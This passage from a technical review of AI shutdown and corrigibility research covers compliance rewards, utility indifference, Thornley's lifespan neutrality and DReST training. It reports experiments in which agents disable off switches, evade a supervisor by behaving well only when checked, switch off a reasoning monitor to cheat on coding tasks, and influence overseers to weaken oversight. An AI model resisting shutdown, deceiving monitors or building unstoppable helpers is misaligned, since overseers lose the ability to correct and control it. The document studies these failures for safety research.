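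A large δ is harmless too. The robot receives it for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. The mechanical arm that defeated utility indifference by pressing the button after a losing coin toss is also useless here. The robot's score is calculated as if it refuses requests, so pressing the button can't raise the score. The robot also can't raise its score by first convincing itself that its prospects are excellent, if the designer gives the reward after the robot has chosen an action but before it acts.

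Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first request arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as it did before. The proof assumes that the original goal is "basic", meaning its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has, and that the agent has a free option to refuse. The performance result also requires the world to respond to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. People may cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent, in which case the new goal would do better than the theorem suggests.

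### What free refusal leaves open

The bonus δ determines whether the robot accepts requests, but it doesn't protect the switch. The robot leaves the switch alone only because disabling it would mean making one fewer cup. Hudson notes that without that loss, the robot would have no reason not to disable the switch, and advises designers to ensure that interference leaves the agent worse off. If the robot could use the switch's wiring to make an extra cup, it would take the wiring.

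Errors in the estimated values also affect some comparisons more than others. As long as the scores for accepting and refusing shutdown use the same estimate, an error changes both equally and accepting still scores δ higher. Under utility indifference, by contrast, compensation that is 5 per cent too low could give the robot a reason to resist. But the robot also compares making coffee with disabling the switch. At γ = 0.999 these are worth 1,000 and 999, so an error of just over 0.1 per cent in one of the two estimates can make disabling the switch score higher.

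The score is calculated as if the robot will keep refusing requests, so, like utility indifference, it still rewards improvements that nobody will use. It also doesn't discourage flattery that helps with the job. Hudson responds that keeping people well informed has to be part of the original goal.

The requirement I find most awkward to state in a safety manual would be the refusal itself.

 

Designers have to build a system that can actually refuse a shutdown request, and it has to refuse occasionally during training, or its estimates of the value of refusing will have no basis in experience. If training then produces a goal other than the intended one, the agent can already resist shutdown without penalty. Hudson's small gridworld agents accepted nearly every request, but they were far too simple to test this danger.

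### Successor agents

An agent that accepts its own shutdown might still build a helper that doesn't. Suppose the coffee robot can build a helper without an off switch, which would make 40 cups, or one with a switch, which would make 30. Building the switch reduces output by 2 cups, and people will turn the helper off before it makes another 8. A penalty worth just over 10 cups for building the helper without a switch would make the robot build the one with a switch.

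Hudson proposes letting the robot also refuse requests on behalf of its helper and any helpers that the helper builds, and scoring actions as if it did so. The helper with a switch then scores 38, and the penalty only has to exceed 2. A smaller gap is safer because the designer has to list the actions that create unstoppable agents, and the robot has reason to look for one that she left out. Hudson's change reduces the most it would give up to find such a loophole from 10 cups to 2.

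The theorem for this extension assumes that the list is complete. No existing definition of "creating an agent" settles whether the list should include writing a script or retraining an existing program, and Hudson leaves this to further research. The essay *Simplifying Corrigibility* favours a narrower definition of corrigibility, which requires only that an agent not resist being shut down. That makes corrigibility easier to achieve, but designers would still need some other way to prevent helpers that can't be shut down.

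### An agent with no preference about its lifespan

POST changes the agent's preferences instead of its options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. The paper defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

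A coffee robot with these preferences would always choose a ten-step life with 8 cups over a ten-step life with 7. It would choose at random between a ten-step life with 8 cups and a hundred-step life with 90, and would still do so if the longer life had 9,000. Thornley's Completeness condition rules out this kind of gap in an agent's preferences.

Outside simple test worlds, an action rarely fixes how long an agent will run, so such a robot would not necessarily choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Resisting may fail, and people may decide not to shut down a robot that obeys. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every possible lifespan some probability whatever it does, so that resisting only makes some lifespans more likely and others less likely.

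The next step relies on the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour you get. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. If you have no preference between the flavours, you keep your dollar. Thornley expects competent agents to behave in the same way. From this assumption, he proves that an agent with no preference between lifespans will never give anything up to make one lifespan more likely than another, a property he calls neutrality.

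In his main example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown.

| Option | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting gives an average of 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares short lives with short lives and long lives with long lives. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both comparisons.

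Neutrality alone doesn't tell an agent what to do when one option is better in a short life and the other in a long one. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent chooses the option with the highest

$$\sum_{l} w_l \, E[u \mid \text{option}, \text{lifespan } l]$$

Here u measures how well the agent does its job, and w_l is a weight that the designer sets for each lifespan l. An ordinary agent would instead weight each lifespan by its probability, which depends on the option. Because w_l is the same for every option, this agent acts as if its choices could not affect when it is shut down.

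Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can add 1 dollar to its user's account now, or add nothing now and 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running. If it weights the two lifespans equally, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

The coffee robot makes one cup fewer if it blocks the overseer's hand, however long it runs. A neutral robot therefore needs no compliance reward, whether it discounts at γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.999, provided that resisting makes the robot lose something and brings no other benefit within a life of a given length. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its job. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Installing several separate shutdown switches would deal with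 that.

Thornley is also not very worried about an agent creating successors. A neutral agent that copies itself produces another neutral agent. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, which overseers could watch for. His reasoning is plausible for copies of a trained model, but less so if the agent can use other AI systems that already exist.

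Some philosophers argue that people can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences by leading it through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill the gaps to protect itself, and in doing so acquire a preference about its lifespan. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself equally well by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training by discounting repeated choices

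Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards POST with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same small world, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. It can't observe or remember which lifespans it chose in earlier episodes. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

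$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

The fraction c/m removes the advantage of a longer life. The numerator c is the total value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could collect in the lifespan it has chosen. If the most it can collect is a coin worth 2 in a short life and a coin worth 4 in a long one, collecting that coin earns it 1 either way (2/2 or 4/4).

The other factor discourages repetition. λ lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike γ, has nothing to do with delay. The number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same lifespan is a, and the number of lifespans available is k. If the agent had divided the i − 1 earlier episodes evenly, it would have chosen each lifespan (i − 1)/k times, so the exponent measures how far it has overused its present choice. With λ = 0.9 and two lifespans, an agent that has chosen the long life ten times in a row gets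 0.9⁵ = 0.59 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and 1.69 times the basic reward for switching.

Over 32 episodes, an agent that collects every coin it can reach earns a total reward of about 15.9 if it always chooses the same lifespan, and about 32.7 on average if it chooses between lifespans at random with equal odds. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, about 32.9, so the agent must not remember its earlier choices. Without that memory, its best option is to choose at random. An earlier paper on DReST proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over such a series chooses evenly between lifespans and collects as much as possible within each.

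Agents trained in this way have learned to vary how long they run before shutdown in small test worlds. But the training only teaches them to choose at random when they know how long they will run under each option. If they also meet Thornley's further conditions, they will not give up reward to run longer when the outcome is uncertain. He expects competent agents to meet those conditions without special training. However, an agent could learn to choose at random only around the coins and buttons of the test worlds, and still give up reward to delay shutdown elsewhere.

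### Decisions that depend on unlikely futures

Hudson objects that an agent that ignores the probability of each lifespan can give too much weight to very unlikely events, and may then do its job badly or resist correction. Suppose the coffee robot can work carefully, with a 99 per cent chance of a long life in which it makes 100 cups. It can also behave so alarmingly that the overseer shuts it down in 999 cases out of 1,000. In the remaining case, she has most likely left the building, and the robot can make 1,000 cups undisturbed. In a short life it makes one cup either way.

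Careful work produces about 99 cups on average, and alarming behaviour about 2. But a neutral robot with equal weights scores careful work at 1 + 100 and alarming behaviour at 1 + 1,000, so it behaves alarmingly. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the same weights apply to both options.

Thornley concedes that neutral agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn its user 1 dollar legally or steal 2, and if it survives to the next step it will earn another 100. Theft makes early shutdown 99 per cent likely, so stealing yields 3 dollars on average, against 100 for acting legally. The neutral agent steals anyway, because theft yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss, and can repeat this for each new kind of recklessness. That works if the damage is small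 enough to repair, but would help little if the first reckless act were a catastrophe.

Such an agent may resist shutdown when surviving is evidence about its own power. Thornley changes the paperclip example so that an agent that resists and survives concludes it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. With equal weights, allowing shutdown now scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10.

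He gives several reasons not to worry much. One is that an agent that obeys and survives also learns that people are willing to let it work, which is useful to know. Another is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent should prefer the feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of a long life only from 10 to 10.01 per cent. This second reason assumes that resistance that takes little effort seldom works, which may not be true of a system that can easily break into other computers.

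Thornley also suggests penalizing resistance, for instance by training a mild aversion to it. In the example, a penalty of just over 3 paperclips for resisting, applied whatever lifespan follows, would make the agent allow shutdown. A modest compliance incentive can therefore be useful with a neutral agent, and the size needed doesn't depend on how much resisting would improve the agent's chance of survival.

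Neutral agents can also gain by arranging to be shut down at convenient times. Suppose an agent has an even chance of good or bad luck. After bad luck, it has a long life and earns 2 dollars in total. After good luck, it would earn 5 dollars in a long life, but there is an 80 per cent chance that people shut it down early, when it has earned only 2. The agent can cut that chance to 20 per cent by first building a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf after good luck. A larger share of its long lives then follow good luck, so the average earned in a long life rises from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars, while the average in a short life stays at 2. The agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free. If it gives the two averages equal weight, a cost of more than about 42 cents would deter it, and Thornley expects such arrangements to be costly in practice.

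### The price of neutrality

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for not paying their taxes or they won't, and that either way they would be better off keeping the money. This person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent ignores the fact that pressing a button could give it a longer life and more coins.

Thornley had considered a similar comparison, to a driver who refuses to pay a shady character to protect his parked car. The driver's reasoning fails because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen intact than save the money and have it smashed. A neutral agent has no preference between a longer life and a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

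That addresses the charge of irrationality but not Thorstad's complaint about performance. He describes a world in which the agent lives for two steps, or for five if it presses the button. An agent trained with DReST chooses the longer life only half the time, no matter how many coins it offers, so the number of coins the agent can lose has no upper limit. The loss in this example is never more than half of the best possible result, but the proportion can be much larger when the agent's behaviour affects the chance of shutdown, as with the thief who earns 3 dollars instead of 100. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify it.

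Cullen and colleagues knowingly accept this drawback. They measure usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects within its chosen lifespan, because an agent that maximised its total would always choose the longer life and might resist shutdown. The drawback is also limited, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral robot still takes care not to break down. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot has four steps before shutdown. Crossing a busy road at once gives it an even chance of 4 units of value or none, while waiting for a gap gives it 3 for certain, so it waits.

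The overseer can also prolong a useful robot's life herself. She gives up a robot that would try to earn a longer life, sometimes by working more carefully and sometimes by deceiving her. How valuable that effort would be to her depends on how well she can tell careful work from deception.

### Ranking obedience above everything else

An agent with lexicographic preferences compares its options on obedience first and considers task reward only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems need such a ranking to give shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks. "Non-Archimedean" means that no number of lower-ranked gains can add up to a higher-ranked one. The coffee robot would not disobey for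 any amount of coffee, so nobody has to calculate a break-even reward.

If task rewards have a known limit, a large enough penalty for disobedience has the same effect as strictly ranking obedience above task reward, as Balogh's result on penalties implies. When rewards lie between 0 and r per step, a penalty above r/(1 − γ) is always enough. This threshold rises with the effective horizon, so a finite weight on obedience has to grow with the horizon, just as a compliance reward does. If task rewards can grow without limit, no finite weight is guaranteed to be enough, but a strict ranking still works.

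It matters that the weight is a fine, because a robot that instead earns a reward W each time it obeys may refuse to shut down so that it can obey many smaller requests later. At γ = 0.99, obeying one such request at every later step would be worth 99W, compared with W for shutting down, however large W is. The same problem keeps Nayebi's guarantee for repeated interaction from covering patient agents, since his deference score gives the agent a point in every round in which it waits for approval.

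In a single round, Nayebi can use modest weights to get the same behaviour as a strict ranking. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest side effect that matters scores −0.5. Weights of 10 for deference, 8 for preserving access to the switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task then satisfy his conditions. An agent that maximises the weighted total waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible side effects, even when doing otherwise would raise its task score.

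### When the safety scores are wrong

A learned agent has only estimates of these scores. Nayebi proved that if the estimated total is never wrong by more than e, and the agent plans perfectly, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible side effect is at most

$$4e\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

where the three Δs measure how far the weights exceed the minimum. For the weights above, they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the limit is 12.8e. An error of 0.01 in the total allows a failure rate of up to 13 per cent. An error of 0.01 in the deference score alone becomes 0.1 once the weight of 10 multiplies it, and the formula then gives more than 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and an actual agent might do much better. But doubling all the weights wouldn't improve the guarantee, because it would double the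 error as well.

A true strict ranking makes such mistakes harder to outweigh. If the robot takes an overseer's joke for a shutdown request, it will shut down no matter how much coffee is lost. If it wrongly counts talking her out of a request as obedience, the ranking won't stop it from persuading her. It might also accept a thief's orders as authorised. An ordinary agent's other goals sometimes limit the damage from one faulty score, but under a strict ranking, lower-ranked goals can't correct a fault in the top-ranked one.

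Uncertainty creates a further problem because options rarely tie on their probability of disobedience. Almost anything the coffee robot does could slightly change the chance that it will miss a later request. The noise of grinding beans might drown out the overseer's voice once in a billion steps. If the robot ranks options strictly by their probability of disobedience, it will never grind beans. With a fine of 1,000 cups, the same risk is an expected loss of only a millionth of a cup, so the robot keeps working.

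A designer can avoid this paralysis by treating very small differences in risk as ties. Nayebi suggests something similar for his low-impact score, which he would round or ignore below a threshold. The designer then has to decide how much risk is negligible. If the threshold is one in a million per step, the robot may take that risk at every step to get a little more coffee, and over a million steps the chance of at least one disobedient act could reach 63 per cent.

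## What happened when reinforcement learning agents were trained to accept shutdown?

The break-even formulas assume an agent that perfectly maximises total reward. A trained agent can behave differently because its learning algorithm optimises something slightly different, or because it never learns that obeying earns more reward. Both have happened in experiments with small simulated agents.

### Algorithms that overlook the off switch

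In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied learning agents whose operators sometimes override their actions. They called an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent these interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa, a related algorithm, has it after a small change.

Both algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow action a in state s. After a step that yields reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards

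$$\underbrace{r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')}_{\text{Q-learning}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')}_{\text{Sarsa}}$$

In Sarsa's formula, a′ is the action that actually comes next. If the operator overrides it, the poor result lowers the estimate for the step that led there, so the agent learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent gets to take it, so the agent learns as if nobody were going to interrupt it.

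*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this in a small world. The agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. It must cross a tile that has a 50 per cent chance of holding it in place until the episode ends at step 100, but it can disable the tile by first stepping on a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world to test language models, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the route via the button as 12.

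Without discounting, the direct route earns 42 points if the agent gets through and −100 if it doesn't, an average of −29. The route via the button always earns 38. An overseer would have to give a reward maximiser 134 points for each interruption to make it leave the button alone. The detour to the button doubles the agent's chance of reaching the goal but delays it by four steps, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.84 (γ⁴ > 1/2).

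Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with γ = 0.99 and gave no reward for compliance. They ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the program recorded when the tile held the agent. The agent had chosen to go left, but the environment made it push upwards against a wall instead. Leike and colleagues had to change the program so that it recorded the result under "up". If the program had recorded it under "left", the agent would have learned that going left from the tile often fails, which is a reason to press the button.

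Earlier researchers thought that whether an agent learns to disable its off switch depends on whether its algorithm learns about the behaviour it is currently following, as Sarsa and A2C do, or about the best possible behaviour, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is wrong. They compared two versions of Sarsa, an "empirical" one that uses the action actually carried out next and a "virtual" one that uses the action the agent would have chosen. Both learn about current behaviour, but only the empirical version learned to disable the off switch.

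They also tested evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. These disabled the switch too. They then tested the same four algorithms on a task with a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. The two that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they calculated the value of drinking as if the agent would still act perfectly afterwards.

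In a third test, about oversight, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how it would behave in the simulation. If it would cheat there, she stops the real run and the agent loses 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

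| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under oversight | Average reward under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats openly, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats openly, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, behaves well in the simulation, cheats in reality | 2.7 |

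An honest agent would score 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies scored higher in all 100 training runs by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores are the most desirable here, because their open cheating shows the overseer that something is wrong with the reward.

For a Q-learning agent, then, the compliance reward needed can be zero even when γ is 0.99. But this holds only if shutdown is an override and the program records it as one. If shutdown is instead a result of the agent entering a certain place, Q-learning takes the loss into account like any other. Hudson objects that the approach works only in a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. Developers also train language models mostly with policy gradients, the family that includes A2C.

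### A bonus four times the size of the goal

Hudson tested compliance rewards directly. The first experiment extends the off-switch world to two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting the agent down. Only one is a proper channel for shutdown. The agent can disable either tile by pressing a button, and it can refuse a proper shutdown without penalty by choosing "refuse" along with its next move. Hudson wanted an agent that disables the improper tile and accepts shutdown at the proper one.

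Reaching the goal earns a reward of 32, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Hudson compared five kinds of training. The first used an ordinary actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The second and third added bonuses of 2 and 128, respectively, for accepting a proper shutdown. The fourth removed the option to refuse. The fifth used the corrigibility transformation, which scores actions as if the agent could refuse without penalty and adds a bonus for accepting, set here to 8.

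An ideal maximiser would usually reject a bonus of 2 for accepting shutdown, because the discounted value of the goal, 32 × 0.95ⁿ at a distance of n steps, falls below 2 only when the goal is more than 54 steps away. It would always accept shutdown for a bonus of 128, because the goal can't be worth more than 32 at any discount factor.

The table shows the results over 64 training runs when both tiles were active at the start, and the results of the second experiment, where the bonuses were 1 and 64.

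| Training | First experiment: accepted shutdown | First experiment: disabled the proper tile | Second experiment: accepted the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Small bonus | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Large bonus | 9% | 11% | 96% |
| Refusal impossible | 0% | 63% | 30% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% | 98% |

In the first experiment, the small bonus failed as predicted, but the large bonus failed too. Agents accepted shutdown in 6 of the 64 runs with the large bonus, compared with 4 with no bonus. With the transformation, they accepted it in 57, which is about as many as possible, since the tile sends a signal only nine times in ten.

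The agents' earlier training probably contributed to the failure. Before they learned from their own attempts, Hudson pretrained them all on 512 episodes in which they took the best route and refused every shutdown. This pretraining also taught them to give accepting some probability, but less than refusing. They then had 1,024 episodes to discover the bonus.

The agents could discover the bonus only by accepting shutdown at the proper tile, which was active in half of the episodes. If an agent accepted on one crossing in twenty, it would have received the bonus at most about 23 times. Hudson suggests that sparse rewards explain why the large bonus worked less well in some versions of the second experiment, and the same explanation fits the first experiment.

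Hudson's measure of acceptance may also have missed some learning. In the final test, each agent always took its most probable action, so an agent that had learned to accept shutdown 40 per cent of the time would have counted as refusing.

The transformed agents had the same pretraining but an easier task to learn, because they received their bonus whenever they chose to accept, whether or not a request arrived. The other agents received theirs only after an actual shutdown. The two groups therefore differed in both their objective and how often they received the bonus. Adding a group of ordinary agents that earned a bonus at every step for being willing to accept would have helped to separate these effects. However, at γ = 0.95, a bonus of 8 per step forever is worth 160, so those agents might have stayed away from the goal to keep collecting the bonus.

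The large bonus also didn't make agents seek shutdown, a side effect that theory predicts. In theory, an agent that crosses the proper tile without receiving a signal should step back and try again until it can collect the bonus of 128. Hudson's agents walked on to the goal instead, which is unsurprising, since most of them hadn't even learned to accept shutdown.

Removing the option to refuse shutdown led the agents to disable the proper tile instead. They did so in 63 per cent of runs, and in 80 per cent when the improper tile was already off. This behaviour is expected given the incentives. If a tile stops the agent nine times in ten, disabling it raises the chance of reaching the goal tenfold, which at γ = 0.95 is worth a detour of up to 44 steps. These agents were also less competent. When only the improper tile was active, they reached the goal in 63 per cent of runs, compared with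 at least 97 per cent for the other groups.

### When a large bonus worked

In Hudson's second experiment, the agent collects fruit and earns a reward of 1 for each piece, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it has a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update, which the agent can accept or refuse. If it accepts, a different policy takes over and collects only ripe fruit. The update changes the goal rather than shutting the agent down, but the agent loses future reward in the same way.

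The agent can earn at most 1 per step from fruit, so its future is worth at most 20 and a bonus of 64 is always enough to make an ideal maximiser accept shutdown. A bonus of 1 makes up for only one piece of fruit, and about two thirds of the fruit the ordinary agents collected was unripe. As the table shows, the agents behaved as the theory predicts. The small bonus made no difference, and with the large one the agents accepted shutdown almost every time.

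This experiment gave the agents much better conditions for learning than the first. Pretraining reinforced accepting and refusing equally, so the agents didn't start with a habit of refusing. Hudson then trained them for 16,384 episodes of up to eight steps, and ran the whole process 32 times. In the version in the table, 60 per cent of the tiles around each tree held fruit, and a quarter of the fruit was supervised, so the agents had many chances to find the bonus. When fruit was scarcer, agents with the large bonus picked less supervised fruit and were less likely to accept an update, but the transformation still worked.

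The large bonus also distorted the agents' behaviour. With only a ripe fruit next to them, they often ignored it and went looking for a supervised one that would trigger the update, though less consistently than a perfect maximiser would. This is a mild case of an agent provoking an intervention because it is rewarded for it. The agents that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.3 where the ordinary agents picked 7.8, and gave up about a third of the ripe fruit as a result.

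Together, the two experiments suggest that a reward-seeking agent needs a compliance reward above the break-even amount to accept shutdown, but that this may not be enough. The agent also has to try obeying often enough to learn what it earns. If a bonus fails, an overseer can't tell from the failure alone whether it was too small or too rarely collected, and a larger bonus would help only if it was too small.

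Hudson later tried the transformation on language models through prompts rather than training. Three models received coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would stop them if their reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the figure fell to 1 per cent. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling" it, so the result may show only that they follow a direct instruction.

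### Agents trained to be neutral about their lifespan

Cullen and colleagues tested DReST, which rewards an agent for varying how long it runs before shutdown, in place of paying it to accept shutdown. They scored each agent on usefulness (the share of available coins it collects within its chosen lifespan) and on neutrality, which measures how unpredictably it chooses between lifespans:

$$-\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l$$

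where p_l is the probability that it chooses lifespan l. With two lifespans, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half of the time. A split of 79 to 21 gives about 0.75.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 small grids using two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 grids with designs they had never seen. Each agent trained for 100 million steps. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of such grids with five possible courses of action, and tested it on 1,000 descriptions with larger coin values. The scores are averages over five training runs.

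| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

Cullen and colleagues reported gains in usefulness of 11 per cent for PPO and 18 per cent for A2C, although the scores in their results imply 17 per cent for A2C. They had not expected any gain. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids and worse on new ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training grids. The random element in DReST may have prevented this. DReST didn't slow learning on the grids, since agents trained with it overtook the ordinary ones on new grids within 10 million steps. The language model, however, took considerably longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

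The usefulness score leaves out the loss from choosing shorter lives, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. The fine-tuned model chose the longer life in 436 of the 1,000 test cases and the shorter one in 564, and it always took the best coin available. If that coin were worth 4 in the longer life and 2 in the shorter one, as in one of the example prompts, the fine-tuned model would collect 2.9 on average, while a model with the ordinary reward would always collect 4.

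Another test came closer to measuring resistance to shutdown. In 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer in a way that increased the model's expected reward but reduced her oversight. The alternative preserved her oversight and gave a higher reward for any given lifespan. The model with ordinary training chose to influence her in 91 per cent of cases, and the DReST model did so in 47 per cent.

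That is a large reduction, but 47 per cent is close to what random choice would give. An agent that was neutral in Thornley's sense would always choose the alternative, which does better whatever the lifespan. The model may simply have carried over its habit of choosing at random to this problem. The result gives little support to Thornley's expectation that competent agents will become neutral without special training, though a model with 3 billion parameters may not be competent enough for a fair test. Cullen and colleagues plan to test neutrality directly.

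### An agent that switches off its supervisor

Balogh simulated an agent that can either bring people water when they ask or disable the supervisor who makes it do so. The program calculates each adjustment to the agent from an exact model of its world, so the agent can learn from a reward without first finding it by chance.

At γ = 0.95 and with a request in half of all steps, the earlier formula implies that the agent should leave the supervisor in place only if the reward for bringing water is at least 0.8165 times the task reward r. With a water reward of 3, r can't exceed about 3.67. Balogh trained agents with that water reward and r = 6, and in all five runs they frequently switched the supervisor off. Because 6 is far above the limit, these runs confirm the direction of the prediction better than its exact value.

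Balogh also tried a gentler supervisor. When an agent didn't fulfill her request for water, she got it herself and let the run continue. Agents almost never switched her off, but they also didn't learn to bring water, because she did it for them. Anyone measuring only how often agents disabled their supervisor would rate these agents as the safest in the study.

### The experiment that nobody has run

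Leike and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, and Hudson and Balogh used 0.95. No published experiment appears to have varied the discount factor or episode length together with the compliance reward. The evidence linking the weight an agent gives to future rewards with its resistance to shutdown therefore comes from theory, such as Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, and from comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways.

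Balogh's world would allow a quick first test. With r = 4 and a reward of 3 for water, the ratio is 0.75. This is above the threshold of 0.66 at γ = 0.9 but below the threshold of 0.96 at γ = 0.99, so the same rewards should produce an agent that keeps its supervisor at γ = 0.9 and disables her at γ = 0.99.

A fuller test could use a simple version of the coffee robot, with a task reward of 1 and N steps of work left after the one in which the shutdown request arrives. If blocking the switch takes up that step, the break-even payment is

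$$b = \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{N})}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor γ | 10 steps left | 100 steps left | 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 62.8 | 99.0 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 95.1 | 632 |

An agent's patience should hardly matter when only 10 steps are left, but with 1,000 left, greater patience should raise the reward needed for compliance about seventyfold. For each of the nine combinations of patience and steps left, an experimenter could offer 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 times the break-even reward. If trained agents behave like ideal reward maximisers, they should switch from resisting shutdown to accepting it between 0.9 and 1.1 times that reward.

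With four learning algorithms and 20 runs of each, this makes 3,600 runs. At a million steps per run, as in the original off-switch experiments, the total is 3.6 billion steps. Cullen and colleagues used 2 billion for their grid agents alone, so this amount of computation is feasible.

Hudson's results suggest first training half of the agents to refuse shutdown, to show how much of any failure comes from an agent's history. They also suggest making every agent accept shutdown in a fixed share of training episodes, so that none fails merely because it never received the reward for accepting. For Q-learning, the experimenter would need to test shutdown both as an override and as an ordinary event in the environment, since Langlois and Everitt's results imply that the agent may not need the reward when shutdown is an override.

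The most informative runs would change the horizon after training. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 learns to accept shutdown for a payment of 10 in episodes where it can see that 10 steps are left. Without training it further, the experimenter then shows it 1,000 remaining steps, which raises the break-even payment to 99. The robot should start to resist if it has learned to compare the payment with its future reward, but should still obey if it has learned a habit of stopping on request.

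## Does trained compliance hold in language models?

A developer can reward a language model for compliance during training, but afterwards the model normally runs with fixed weights and receives no reward. Only the disposition that the earlier rewards produced remains, so for every language model in use, it matters whether the model learned to weigh a reward or only picked up a habit of stopping.

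The break-even formulas would apply to such a model if it valued reward, expected to receive some, and weighed it over a horizon that the designer knew. The designer can't safely assume any of these conditions. Training may have given the model other aims, as Turner argued, and those aims may extend beyond any training episode. Researchers have inferred discount rates from models' choices about money, but these rates change with the prompt, so the designer can't rely on them to determine the model's horizon.

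### Discounting in training

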